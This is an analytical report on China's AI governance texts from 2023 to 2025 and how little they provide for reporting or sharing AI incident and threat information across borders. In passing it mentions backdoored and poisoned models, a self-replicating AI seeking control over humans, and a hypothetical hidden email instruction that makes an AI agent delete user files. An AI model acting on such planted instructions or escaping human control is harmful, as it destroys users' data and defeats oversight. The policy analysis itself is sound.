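# China's official proposals for international sharing of AI incident and safety information

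## October 2023 to mid-2024: the Global AI Governance Initiative calls for information exchange

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has published a series of proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. They include a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023, a 13-point action plan from 2025, and an intergovernmental organisation founded in Shanghai in July 2026. All of them bear on who tells other countries when an AI system fails or someone misuses it. In the earliest texts, from October 2023 to July 2024, China asked states to exchange information about how they govern AI, but did not yet ask them to tell each other about incidents.

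### Reporting, sharing and responding

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, through failure, misuse or attack. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the three terms at the start of the title, which are often used as synonyms. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

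Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of a particular incident, usually within a deadline. The information flows one way, and the duty to report usually comes from law. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge, mostly in both directions and mostly before anything has gone wrong. It depends heavily on trust, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that it quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. Emergency response, which the Forum calls incident response, covers the plans, drills and actions for containing an incident once someone has detected it. A government can promise any one of these without the other two. For example, an office that receives reports may have no capacity to act on them.

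It also matters what the information is about. Suppose criminals use a language model to break into a hospital's network. The government there could tell its neighbours four different things:

- **Good practice and policy:** how it requires developers to test models before release.
- **Safety test results:** how well this model had scored on tests of hacking ability.
- **Threats and vulnerabilities:** the trick that got past the model's safeguards, so that others can block it.
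- **A report of the particular incident:** which model, which hospital, when, and with what damage.

Governments give up little by sharing good practice, since they publish much of it anyway. The other three kinds of information can expose weaknesses in a product or network that a rival state might exploit. A government could keep a promise to "exchange information" just by sending policy papers, so the promise means little unless the kind of information is clear.

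### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. Chinese drafters used "security" in the English title they gave a 2025 national standard for generative AI. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mostly uses "safety", because the translators judged that the drafters mainly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

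Neither "safety" nor "security" conveys everything that Chinese regulators mean by *anquan*. In the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville notes that the Chinese standards list 31 main *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must test their models against at least 2,000 questions, and a set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville concludes that the consensus outsiders see on "AI safety" is partly a product of translation.

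The meaning of *anquan* has to be judged from context each time. In July 2024, Communist Party leaders called for oversight of AI *anquan* alongside passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, therefore reads the call as a concern with large-scale danger to the public.

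Because of this ambiguity, a foreign government that agreed to exchange reports of *anquan* incidents might expect them to cover accidents and hacking, and then find that China also includes chatbots that break political rules.

### The Chinese bodies involved

Four bodies recur in these proposals. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents and explains them to other governments. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, makes rules for domestic AI services, and developers must file their models with it before a public launch. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do AI safety work, describes TC260 as a committee within the national standards body that writes cybersecurity and AI standards. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, detects and warns of cyber incidents, coordinates the response to them and runs a national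 vulnerability database, according to the Cyber Policy Portal's entry *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC)*.

The regulator and the standards committee are closely linked. A meeting agenda from SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards work, lists a deputy director of CAC as TC260's chairman. CNCERT had foreign contacts for ordinary cyber incidents well before China made any proposal on AI. According to *CNCERT network security incident disposal cooperation* (2022), from the state-run China Daily, it had 275 partner organisations in 82 countries and regions.

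### What China asked for in October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Digital Watch reported in *China launches global AI governance initiative* that CAC released the text. The official English version, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a short introduction and eleven proposals, about two pages in all.

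In the introduction, China asks every state to "enhance information exchange and technological cooperation on the governance of AI". The phrase "on the governance of AI" narrows the request considerably, since it makes governance the subject of the exchange. The Chinese original, 全球人工智能治理倡议 (2023), also from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses a milder verb. The English has "call on", but the Chinese has *chongshen* (重申), "reaffirm", which suggests that China was restating a position it already held.

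Several of the eleven proposals come near the subject of incidents:

- **Testing.** China wants "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". It does not propose that states show each other the results. TC260 supplied a technical follow-up in September 2024, its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- **Response.** The same proposal asks for tiered management of AI "for rapid and effective response", without saying who responds, or to what.
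- **Misuse.** States should work together against terrorists and criminal groups that misuse AI. Doing so would presumably require them to exchange warnings, but the drafters left that step out.
- **Communication.** States should conduct risk assessments and "policy communication" and "share best practices".

Only the Initiative's item on communication describes states exchanging information, and that information concerns good practice and policy. The word "incident" does not appear in the English text. The Initiative specifies no recipient for the information and no channel for sending it, such as a contact point in each country. The introduction welcomes governments, companies, research institutes and individuals as participants in governance but does not make any of them responsible for sending or receiving information. Nearly all the provisions are worded with "should". The Initiative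 sets no deadlines, saying only that the response should be "rapid" and that states should address ethical concerns "in a timely manner".

The foreign ministry does not seem to have regarded information exchange as central to the initiative. Its spokesperson listed the core components on the day of the announcement, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The list includes risk-based testing, help for developing countries and a possible UN institution, but not information exchange.

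### Sovereignty and "exclusive groups"

Two further proposals affect what sharing could mean in practice. The first says that anyone providing AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. The Chinese text, unlike the English, adds that providers should accept that country's legal jurisdiction. It follows that if a foreign company's model failed in China, Chinese regulators would handle the matter, and the company's home government would have no claim to be told. The second proposal, on communication, similarly asks for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Each state would therefore decide for itself what counts as an incident and whether to disclose it abroad.

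The other proposal opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development, along with "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The evident target is American export controls on advanced chips. Read literally, the objection to exclusive groups covers only those that hold other countries back, so it would not apply to a small group of states that shared warnings about vulnerabilities. But Chinese diplomats had used the complaint more broadly. Huang, in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, quotes China's UN ambassador, who in July 2023 accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs".

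Sensitive information is usually shared within small groups, which makes a serious exchange difficult in a forum open to every state. The Frontier Model Forum began its information-sharing scheme with six member companies, under a written agreement that restricts how recipients may use what they learn. A forum open to every state can easily circulate good practice, but it would be harder to share a working method of defeating a model's safeguards with 193 governments.

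Chinese officials also tied cooperation on governance to access to technology. At a briefing for foreign media in November 2023, Gao Lin of CAC asked, "if we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?" Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*, which reproduced the remarks, interpreted this to mean that common governance requires common development. On that view, export controls are also a reason to limit the exchange of safety information.

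### To the United Nations and Bletchley Park

China wanted the UN to be the venue. In the Initiative, it supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI, which commits it to talks but leaves the institution's tasks open. China's own later answer was the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in 2026. Five days after Xi's speech, Ambassador Zhang Jun sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General with a short letter, which the UN circulated on 30 October as document A/78/565. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) offers the text "for your reference" and asks for its circulation under five agenda items, including information security, cybercrime and the convention on biological weapons. He requested no vote or follow-up. The text has stayed in official use, and China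 submitted it again to a UN panel in November 2025 (UNCTAD, *Contribution by China*, 2025).

At the start of November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Former prime minister Liz Truss had asked the government to reconsider China's invitation (Eto 2023, *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*). China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and joined 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union, in the summit's declaration.

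*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, says more than the Initiative does about the most capable models. Its signatories agree to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern", build a shared scientific understanding of them, and support an international network of research on the subject. They also encourage developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". The declaration therefore covers testing and scientific evidence, but it doesn't mention notifying anyone of an incident. Sheehan notes that it placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that China had another motive for signing, which was to remain part of the international discussions.

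On the second day at Bletchley, a narrower group met with leading AI companies for a more detailed discussion of safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, but not China. Chinese officials were promoting the Initiative to foreign journalists that same month.

### How outsiders first read the Initiative

Early readers outside China disagreed about how substantive the initiative was. Eto, a China specialist at Japan's Institute of Geoeconomics, said the document is "short and lacks depth". Eto thought Beijing was competing to write the rules for AI and had adopted the standpoint of developing countries to win their support. Eto still thought other countries needed to involve China, and suggested that all sides might share a rule on watermarking AI-generated images.

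Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, was more hopeful. Huang identified three Chinese priorities (sovereignty, access to AI, and security) and thought the third showed a move from lofty statements to "more concrete suggestions". Risk-based testing resembled what the United States, Britain and the EU had proposed, and Huang thought it could support cooperation. The newsletter's editor, however, added "whatever that means!" after the phrase about tiered management. Huang also noticed that the official English used "security" where earlier Chinese statements had used "safety", and suggested that Beijing might be turning to more pragmatic concerns. The Chinese word for both is *anquan*, so the new English wording is weak evidence of a change in policy.

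Huang has a point about testing, because the Initiative did overlap with Western proposals there, but Eto's judgement fits the text on information exchange better. Chinese officials described the response as warm. In Global Times' *China-proposed Global AI Governance Initiative receives positive feedback* (2023), they reported that many countries were eager to strengthen "policy communication" with China, which again involves the kind of information that is easiest to share.

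### The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024

The World AI Conference, held annually in Shanghai, issued the next text, the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office published in English. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference on 4 July 2024. Nine Chinese bodies hosted it, including the foreign ministry, CAC and the Shanghai government, according to Huanqiu's *推动人工智能共治共享,世界需要“中国方案”* (2024), a commentary calling for a Chinese approach to shared AI governance. The declaration's sentences begin "We agree" and "We resolve", but it has no list of signatories to identify "we", so it is hard to hold any particular state to it.

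*China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024), written from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the declaration as extending and implementing the 2023 Initiative. This is accurate for information sharing, though the extension is modest. The unnamed parties agree to "share policies and practices of AI testing, assessment, certification and regulation" with international organisations and professional institutes. The Initiative referred only to "best practices", while the declaration specifies what the practices concern and, for the first time, gives some indication of whom to share them with. The parties would share how they test AI, but the declaration does not mention sharing the test results.

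The "testing and assessment system" in the 2023 Initiative could have meant one international system or many national ones. The 2024 Shanghai Declaration encourages countries to establish such a system "in light of their national conditions", which suggests national systems. Comparing these systems would require a further agreement.

The declaration uses firmer language on threats. The parties "resolve" to strengthen AI-related cybersecurity and prevent hacking, and "decide" to jointly combat the use of AI to manipulate public opinion. They name no procedure for one country to warn another. The declaration ends by inviting governments, scientists and industry to send "positive responses", but doesn't say where to send them.

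## September 2024 to September 2025: TC260's frameworks and the reporting of incidents inside China

China's next text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), usually called Framework 1.0, appeared on 9 September 2024, two months after the Shanghai Declaration. At 27 pages, it was far more detailed. It was also the first text in the series to cover reporting AI incidents, but the reports go to Chinese authorities, not to other governments.

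TC260 wrote the framework to implement the 2023 Initiative and provided an official English version. It is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens it to a "toolbox" whose main value was in preparing for more detailed rules.

The framework first lists two kinds of risk. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as poisoned training data or a backdoor that an attacker has hidden in a model. Application risks come from how people use it, and range from phishing emails to help with building biological weapons. The last one listed is an AI that copies itself and tries to take control from humans. TC260 then proposes technical countermeasures, ten broader governance measures (5.1 to 5.10), and guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors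 and the general public. Measure 5.1 repeats the Initiative's call for risk-based testing almost word for word. The new material on incidents is in measure 5.7 and the guidelines for service providers.

### Tracking, reporting and drills

Section 5.7 covers information sharing, reporting and emergency response in a single paragraph, which sets out three tasks:

- **Tracking.** "We" should continuously follow and analyse vulnerabilities, defects, threats and safety incidents across AI software, hardware and services.
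- **Reporting and sharing.** "We" should work with developers and service providers to set up a mechanism for reporting and sharing information on "risks and threats".
- **Emergency response.** "We" should write emergency plans, hold drills and deal with incidents quickly.

TC260 does not identify the "we". Since the tasks include coordinating companies, it presumably means regulators and the technical bodies that work for them, such as CNCERT. The wording also leaves incidents out of the sharing mechanism, which covers only risks and threats, and lists them under tracking and emergency response instead. If criminals used a model to break into a hospital, other Chinese developers might learn how the criminals got past the model's safeguards without learning which hospital they attacked. That would be a sensible division, though TC260 may not have intended it.

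In guideline 6.2(h), TC260 states that companies that run AI services "should promptly report safety and security incidents and vulnerabilities" to the competent authorities. It does not specify which authorities, how soon, how serious an incident must be, or what a report should contain.

Some Western rules are more exact, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares several. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days when an incident causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

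Guideline 6.2(h) applies only to service providers. TC260 asks model developers to test regularly and write detailed reports on any safety problems they find, but does not ask them to send those reports to a regulator. So a company that only releases a model for others to run would have no specific instruction to report a flaw, apart from any mechanism the authorities set up under 5.7.

### International cooperation as a separate subject

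In section 5.10 of its framework, TC260 supports a UN institution for AI governance, and international cooperation through APEC, the G20 and BRICS, as well as with Belt and Road partners and developing countries. It also proposes studying an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries a stronger voice. It says companies and institutions should share "best practices" with foreign counterparts and help write international safety standards. The section does not mention incidents, threats or vulnerabilities.

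Framework 1.0 provides for companies to report incidents and flaws to Chinese authorities and for good practice to be shared abroad. It does not prescribe a way for regulators in Beijing to pass those reports on to other countries.

A table at the end of the framework matches risks to governance measures, and it also keeps information sharing separate from international cooperation. It pairs information sharing and emergency response with defects, backdoors, weak computing infrastructure and broken supply chains, and international cooperation with the application risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. One country might urgently need to hear about these latter dangers from another, but the cooperation TC260 proposes for them consists of institution-building, best practices and standards.

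The supply-chain entry shows again how broad *anquan* is. TC260 counts export restrictions by "certain countries" as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

TC260 also reminds companies of limits on what may leave China. AI services offered across borders should follow the rules on cross-border data, and models and algorithms supplied abroad should comply with export controls. A useful incident report may have to include users' conversations or technical details of a model, so either set of rules could delay it even if the company is willing to share it.

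### Framework 2.0

TC260 and CNCERT released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, lists it among non-binding guidance, so the framework's legal status had not changed.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies the main revisions. TC260 added a third category of risks, called "derivative" risks, which covers wider effects on society and the environment such as job losses and energy use. It introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use an AI system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It also replaced the guidelines for each group of actors with guidelines for each stage of a system's life cycle.

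The reorganisation removed the separate set of guidelines for service providers, where TC260 had placed the instruction to report incidents. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the new set, including logging while a system is running and the ability to return to an earlier version. Logs and old versions would help investigators reconstruct an incident, but neither measure requires a company to report it.

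Geopolitechs also mentions "shared risk databases" among the governance measures in 2.0. These could put into practice the sharing mechanism that TC260 had proposed a year earlier. However, Geopolitechs lists them alongside ethical reviews, evaluation systems and grading by sector, which are mostly domestic tools, and does not say that foreign governments would have access.

Framework 1.0 already warned of AI that replicates itself, so version 2.0 differs more in its remedies for loss of control than in its concern about it. According to Sheehan and Singer's Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), version 2.0 proposes "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. It also puts human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. Zhang and colleagues add that TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle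 and called for more consensus on addressing it together.

Version 2.0 gave open-source models much more attention. Chinese developers had released many models that anyone could download and modify, and Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. A defect in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain a downloaded model for their own purposes. TC260 proposes assessing more carefully how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find "unsatisfying". Sharing warnings would be an obvious complement, because the people who need to fix an open model may be in any country, and its developer may not know who they are.

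Section 5.10 of Framework 1.0 already named the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, so Geopolitechs overstates the contrast when it says that 1.0 emphasised best practices while 2.0 goes further by calling for global rules through those forums. According to Sheehan and Singer, a few passages of 2.0 call for international cooperation such as sharing information on AI threats as they emerge. This is a more substantial change, because in 1.0 TC260 had discussed sharing threat information only among Chinese companies and authorities.

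### Written for China or for the world?

How much weight to give those passages depends on whom the framework is meant for. TC260 linked it to the 2023 Initiative and translated both versions into English, which Sheehan and Singer treat as evidence of an international audience, but they conclude that the audience is mainly domestic. CAC launched version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, where China instead presented an initiative on spreading AI through the economy.

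The framework also quickly led to work on standards at home. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer thought China was leading by example and "not laying the groundwork for any specific international agreement on AI".

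Geopolitechs sees more of an outward turn. It describes Framework 1.0 as a declaration and Framework 2.0 as an instruction manual, and says that China's approach has moved "from a domestic focus to an international presence". CAC's announcement partly supports this reading, since it refers to a governance model that crosses borders. China Daily also quoted an expert, Hong, who said the measures showed China's openness to cooperation.

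Sheehan and Singer make the stronger case on incident information. An instruction manual for sharing it across borders would have to name a sender and a recipient, and neither appears in any of these readings of 2.0. Geopolitechs itself expected CAC to keep to its domestic system and leave international representation to the organisation China was then planning.

### The emergency guide for generative AI

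TC260 finalised a guide to security emergencies in generative AI services on the same day as Framework 2.0, as one of its *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* reports that TC260 published a draft on 18 December 2024 and accepted comments until the end of that month. The guide supplies much of the detail missing from section 5.7.

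Providers first classify an incident using ten categories that TC260 took from an existing national standard on cybersecurity incidents. The categories cover accidents as well as attacks and forbidden content. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) gives content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks as examples, and Zhang and colleagues mention tampering with models.

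Providers then grade the incident. The draft has four levels, which Digital Policy Alert translates as particularly severe, severe, moderate and general, and the final guide also has four. The grade depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. Framework 2.0 has five levels, but they measure the risk a system poses before any incident happens. Chinese officials also use four grades elsewhere, for example in the industry ministry's trial emergency plan for data security incidents, which covers only incidents in China.

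The response itself has four phases, which TC260 adopted from China's Emergency Response Law:

1. **Prevention and preparedness:** providers make plans before anything goes wrong.
2. **Monitoring and early warning:** they watch for trouble continuously, and TC260 recommends automated monitoring of what goes into and comes out of a model.
3. **Response and rescue:** they act quickly to contain the emergency.
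4. **Recovery and reconstruction:** they assess how well they responded.

China already used this sequence for natural disasters and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues see the parallel as deliberate, since the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But they find that existing measures deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They recommend dedicated channels for developers of the most advanced models to disclose incidents to the government, which suggests that even domestic reporting was incomplete.

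### The binding rules on incidents and vulnerabilities

Two binding general cybersecurity instruments matter more than the guidance when a company decides whom to tell. Lawyers generally describe CAC's 2025 measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents as requiring network operators to report the more serious incidents to the authorities within hours. The measures apply once an incident has occurred, so an unexploited flaw would not normally trigger them.

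China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products are usually read as requiring a product's maker to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also bar people who find vulnerabilities from giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. It is unclear how far the rules apply to AI. A bug in the software around a model fits them easily, but a prompt that makes the model misbehave may not count as a vulnerability in a network product.

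### A dangerous flaw in a model used abroad

Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs an AI agent for customers in China and has also released the underlying model for anyone to download. Firms in Brazil and Germany run their own copies. The company's engineers discover that a hidden instruction in an email can make the agent delete all of a user's files, though no one has exploited the flaw yet.

The company's first duty is to the Chinese authorities. Framework 1.0 asked service providers to report vulnerabilities promptly, and the 2021 rules, if they cover the flaw, require them to do so by a deadline. If an attacker then uses the flaw against Chinese customers, the company would grade the incident under the emergency guide and might also have to report it under CAC's measures.

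It is less clear whom the company may tell. It can repair its own service, and it could warn other Chinese developers through the kind of mechanism TC260 proposed. The Brazilian and German firms are harder to help because the company cannot repair the copies they run on their own computers. Publishing the flaw with a fix would reach them but would also inform attackers. Warning them privately before publication would be safer for users, but it might breach the 2021 rules unless the foreign firms count as makers of the affected product.

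A European regulator might still learn of the problem through the EU's AI Act, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, has a rapid reporting mechanism for companies that place high-risk AI systems on the European market. If the Hangzhou company sold such a system in Germany and the flaw caused a serious incident there, it could have to report to a European authority. This is consistent with the 2023 Initiative, under which providers should obey the laws of the countries they serve. But the duty would come from European law, so a government without a similar law could not rely on it.

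The prescribed route otherwise ends with the Chinese authorities. CNCERT could pass on a warning to its foreign partners, but Framework 1.0 does not include this step. Chinese agencies could also publish an alert, as they did in early 2026 over OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues report that in February the industry ministry's vulnerability database carried a warning about unauthorised operations. In March, CNCERT warned that the agent might misunderstand its users and delete emails or core business data. Anyone abroad could read these notices, but Chinese agencies decided when to issue them and how much to reveal.

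Few other governments have set up a way to pass incident information to other countries either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose lead authors include Chinese and British researchers, assessed public evidence from 24 countries up to August 2026. About a quarter of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

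## July 2025: the Global AI Governance Action Plan takes up risk testing, information sharing and emergency response

China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, ten months after Framework 1.0 and seven weeks before Framework 2.0. Much of its passage on safety closely resembles TC260's domestic guidance. It was the first of China's international proposals to mention emergency response and sharing threat information.

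### A proposal without signatories

*Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the conference as its publisher. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards body ANSI, reports that Premier Li Qiang announced the plan and describes the plan as practical steps to implement the 2023 Initiative.

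The Global AI Governance Action Plan puts forward thirteen points and calls on "all parties" to act on them. It lists no signatories, so it is a proposal and binds nobody. Most of the provisions in the English version begin "We need to". The Chinese sentences mostly have no subject, which is normal in Chinese policy documents but leaves it unclear who should act. China has since treated the plan as an official position, and included it with the 2023 Initiative in the submission that UNCTAD published in November 2025.

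The White House had released its own AI Action Plan a few days earlier. CADE's *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy* (2025) contrasts the US emphasis on promoting American models with China's emphasis on multilateralism and development. The timing sharpened that contrast, but China is very unlikely to have written the plan as a reply, since the conference takes place every July and much of the plan's wording is older.

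### Point 10 and Framework 1.0

The Global AI Governance Action Plan covers AI safety in Point 10, which is six sentences long. It calls for timely risk assessment and measures aimed at the risks found. A single sentence then proposes information sharing, emergency response, a system for testing AI, and tiered management, meaning stricter treatment for riskier systems. The plan also calls for data protection, secure development and research, and "traceability", which would let someone establish which service was behind a harmful output. Point 10 ends by proposing open platforms for best practices.

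Nearly all of this has a counterpart in TC260's English version of Framework 1.0:

| Subject | Framework 1.0 | 2025 Action Plan, point 10 | What the drafters changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment (1.2) | "tailored preventive measures" | "targeted prevention and response measures" | Dropped the reference to government oversight |
| Tiers and testing (5.1) | "tiered and category-based management"; testing "based on AI risk levels" | "categorized and tiered management approaches"; "risk testing and evaluation system" | Dropped the registration of AI systems above a computing threshold |
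| Information and emergencies (5.7) | "emergency response of AI safety risks and threats" | The same phrase | Dropped tracking, reporting, incidents and drills |
| Data (5.3) | Better "regulations" on data security and personal information | Better "standards" on the same subjects | Shortened the list of stages at which data needs protection |
| Secure development (4.1.1) | "secure development standards" | The same phrase | Dropped the aim of removing discriminatory tendencies |
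| Traceability (5.2) | "traceability management system for AI services" | The same phrase, in the plural | Dropped digital certificates and output labels |
| Best practices (1.4) | "open platforms"; best practices "shared worldwide" | "open platforms to share best practices" | Almost nothing |

The phrase "emergency response of" is odd enough English that coincidence is unlikely. A translator could have copied it from TC260's version, so the English alone doesn't show how closely the plan's drafters followed the framework. But the plan's Chinese text, like section 5.7, calls for "mechanisms" for information sharing and emergency response, although the plan's official English omits the word.

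Some of the plan's wording is older than the framework. The 2023 Initiative already included the testing system and used the same Chinese term for tiered management, *fenlei fenji guanli* (分类分级管理), as the 2025 plan. Both items appeared first in an international text, then in the domestic framework, and then in the global plan. Threat information, emergency response and the traceability of AI services are better examples of domestic wording in a global text.

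The wording may plausibly have come through CAC, a host of the 2024 Shanghai conference. TC260 and CNCERT are both under CAC, according to Sheehan and Singer (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The drafters may have borrowed the wording simply because their colleagues had already approved it. They reused other texts just as freely. For example, a Chinese phrase in point 6 about building high-quality datasets to "nourish" AI development comes word for word from the 2024 Shanghai Declaration.

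### Threat information, but not incident reports

The Chinese and English versions of point 10 differ on information sharing. The English version proposes to "promote the sharing of information" about risks and threats. The Chinese version refers more narrowly to "threat information sharing" (*weixie xinxi gongxiang*, 威胁信息共享). It also includes a commitment, missing from the English, to advance the building of mechanisms for such sharing and for emergency response.

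Threat information, such as a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, goes well beyond the good practice and policy in the Initiative and the Shanghai Declaration, but it doesn't include reports of particular incidents. Point 10 leaves out incidents and a mechanism for reporting risks, both of which Section 5.7 of Framework 1.0 had mentioned.

Point 10 also leaves unclear whether one mechanism would join many countries or each country would have its own. TC260 had designed its mechanism for Chinese companies and authorities, and the plan moves the idea into a global text without saying who should carry it out. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, lists "a global framework" for sharing threat information among the plan's provisions in its newsletter's *Special Edition* (2025) on the conference. The plan's global audience lends some support to this more hopeful interpretation.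 But point 10 explicitly mentions international cooperation only in its sentence about open platforms and best practices, so a government that set up a purely domestic system could reasonably say it had met point 10.

According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities were extending their four-phase emergency response system to advanced AI, but concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still under development.

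### Test results, companies and the UN

In point 12, on helping developing countries, the Action Plan encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". This proposal may matter as much as point 10. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test of a product instead of repeating it. For instance, if a Chinese laboratory had tested a medical chatbot, a regulator in Kenya could rely on the result.

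That would require the laboratory to show the regulator at least some of its results, whereas the Shanghai Declaration had offered only to share testing policies and practices. In September 2024, China took an intermediate step by publishing a plan on AI capacity-building for developing countries. In the Chinese text, reproduced by UNCTAD, China supports a globally "interoperable" framework under the UN for assessing AI safety risks.

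Because *anquan* also covers political content, a foreign regulator would need to know which parts of a "safe" result it was accepting. The Action Plan does not specify whether recognition would cover every subject or only agreed ones, such as resistance to hacking.

Point 13 calls for companies from different countries to hold exchanges and cooperate on safety in "specific domains and scenarios". It also calls for think tanks and forums to create platforms where researchers, developers and governance departments can stay in touch on technology and policy. These contacts could be useful because engineers often learn of a flaw before any ministry does, but Point 13 does not mention flaws or warnings.

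In point 11, China backs the UN as the main channel for digital governance and supports the early start of two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### What the Hangzhou company would still not know

Point 10 would have given little guidance to the Hangzhou company that found a file-deleting flaw in its AI agent. The flaw looks like a threat, so the Chinese wording seems to cover it, but point 10 does not define "threat" or use any term for an incident. It also sets no threshold of seriousness, so the company could not tell whether a flaw that nobody has exploited is serious enough to share.

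The Global AI Governance Action Plan does not specify who should share safety information, who should receive it, or how quickly. Its open platforms are for best practices, so details of a working attack would not belong there. A private warning would need confidentiality rules, which the plan lacks. Point 5 favours the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources but does not specify who decides what is sensitive.

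The company would have no duty to warn anyone abroad, and point 10 would not override China's 2021 vulnerability rules if they applied to the flaw.

### Safety, development or influence

Analysts disagree about the plan's main purpose. Concordia AI's list supports reading it as an opening for cooperation on safety, since it also includes mutually recognised testing and more investment in interpretability. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) likewise describes a road map that emphasises multilateral collaboration on AI safety, alongside infrastructure. The plan's text partly supports this reading. Threat information and mutual recognition are additions to what China proposed in 2023, and both would be sensible subjects for negotiation, but the plan sets out no procedure for either.

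The consultancy Sinolytics puts development first. Tao (2025), in *South-South cooperation*, argues that China presents itself as a partner and capacity-builder for developing countries, and that the Initiative and the Action Plan both highlight support for them. This emphasis on development fits the plan's proportions better. Most of the thirteen points concern innovation, infrastructure, data, energy and the spread of AI. Only one is devoted to safety, although points 5, 8, 9, 12 and 13 also touch on it. Point 9, for example, calls for regular safety assessments of AI used in public services. The drafters also placed mutual recognition under aid to developing countries, which suggests that they saw shared testing partly as development assistance.

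Tao also sees a wider contest between China and the United States for influence and markets. Point 8 is mixed evidence for this. It supports existing standards bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization, and does not call for anyone to adopt Chinese standards. But it does call for a "widely recognized safety governance framework", and the vocabulary it proposes for that framework is largely TC260's. Mutual recognition could also help Chinese companies sell abroad if other countries accepted Chinese tests. The text doesn't show that influence or sales were the aim, and the plan is too general to give China much control over rules by itself.

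The Chinese scholars Liu and Xu (2025) put security at the centre of China's approach to AI safety governance. Their article, *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, links that approach to Xi's Global Security Initiative and its formula of common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security. The formula appears in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and in Framework 1.0, but not in the Action Plan, whose stated principles include "aligning with development goals". Their account therefore fits the earlier documents better.

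The developmental reading explains most of the text. It suggests that China would accept slow progress on the safety provisions while the rest of the plan went ahead, though it doesn't mean those provisions are empty.

### The following year

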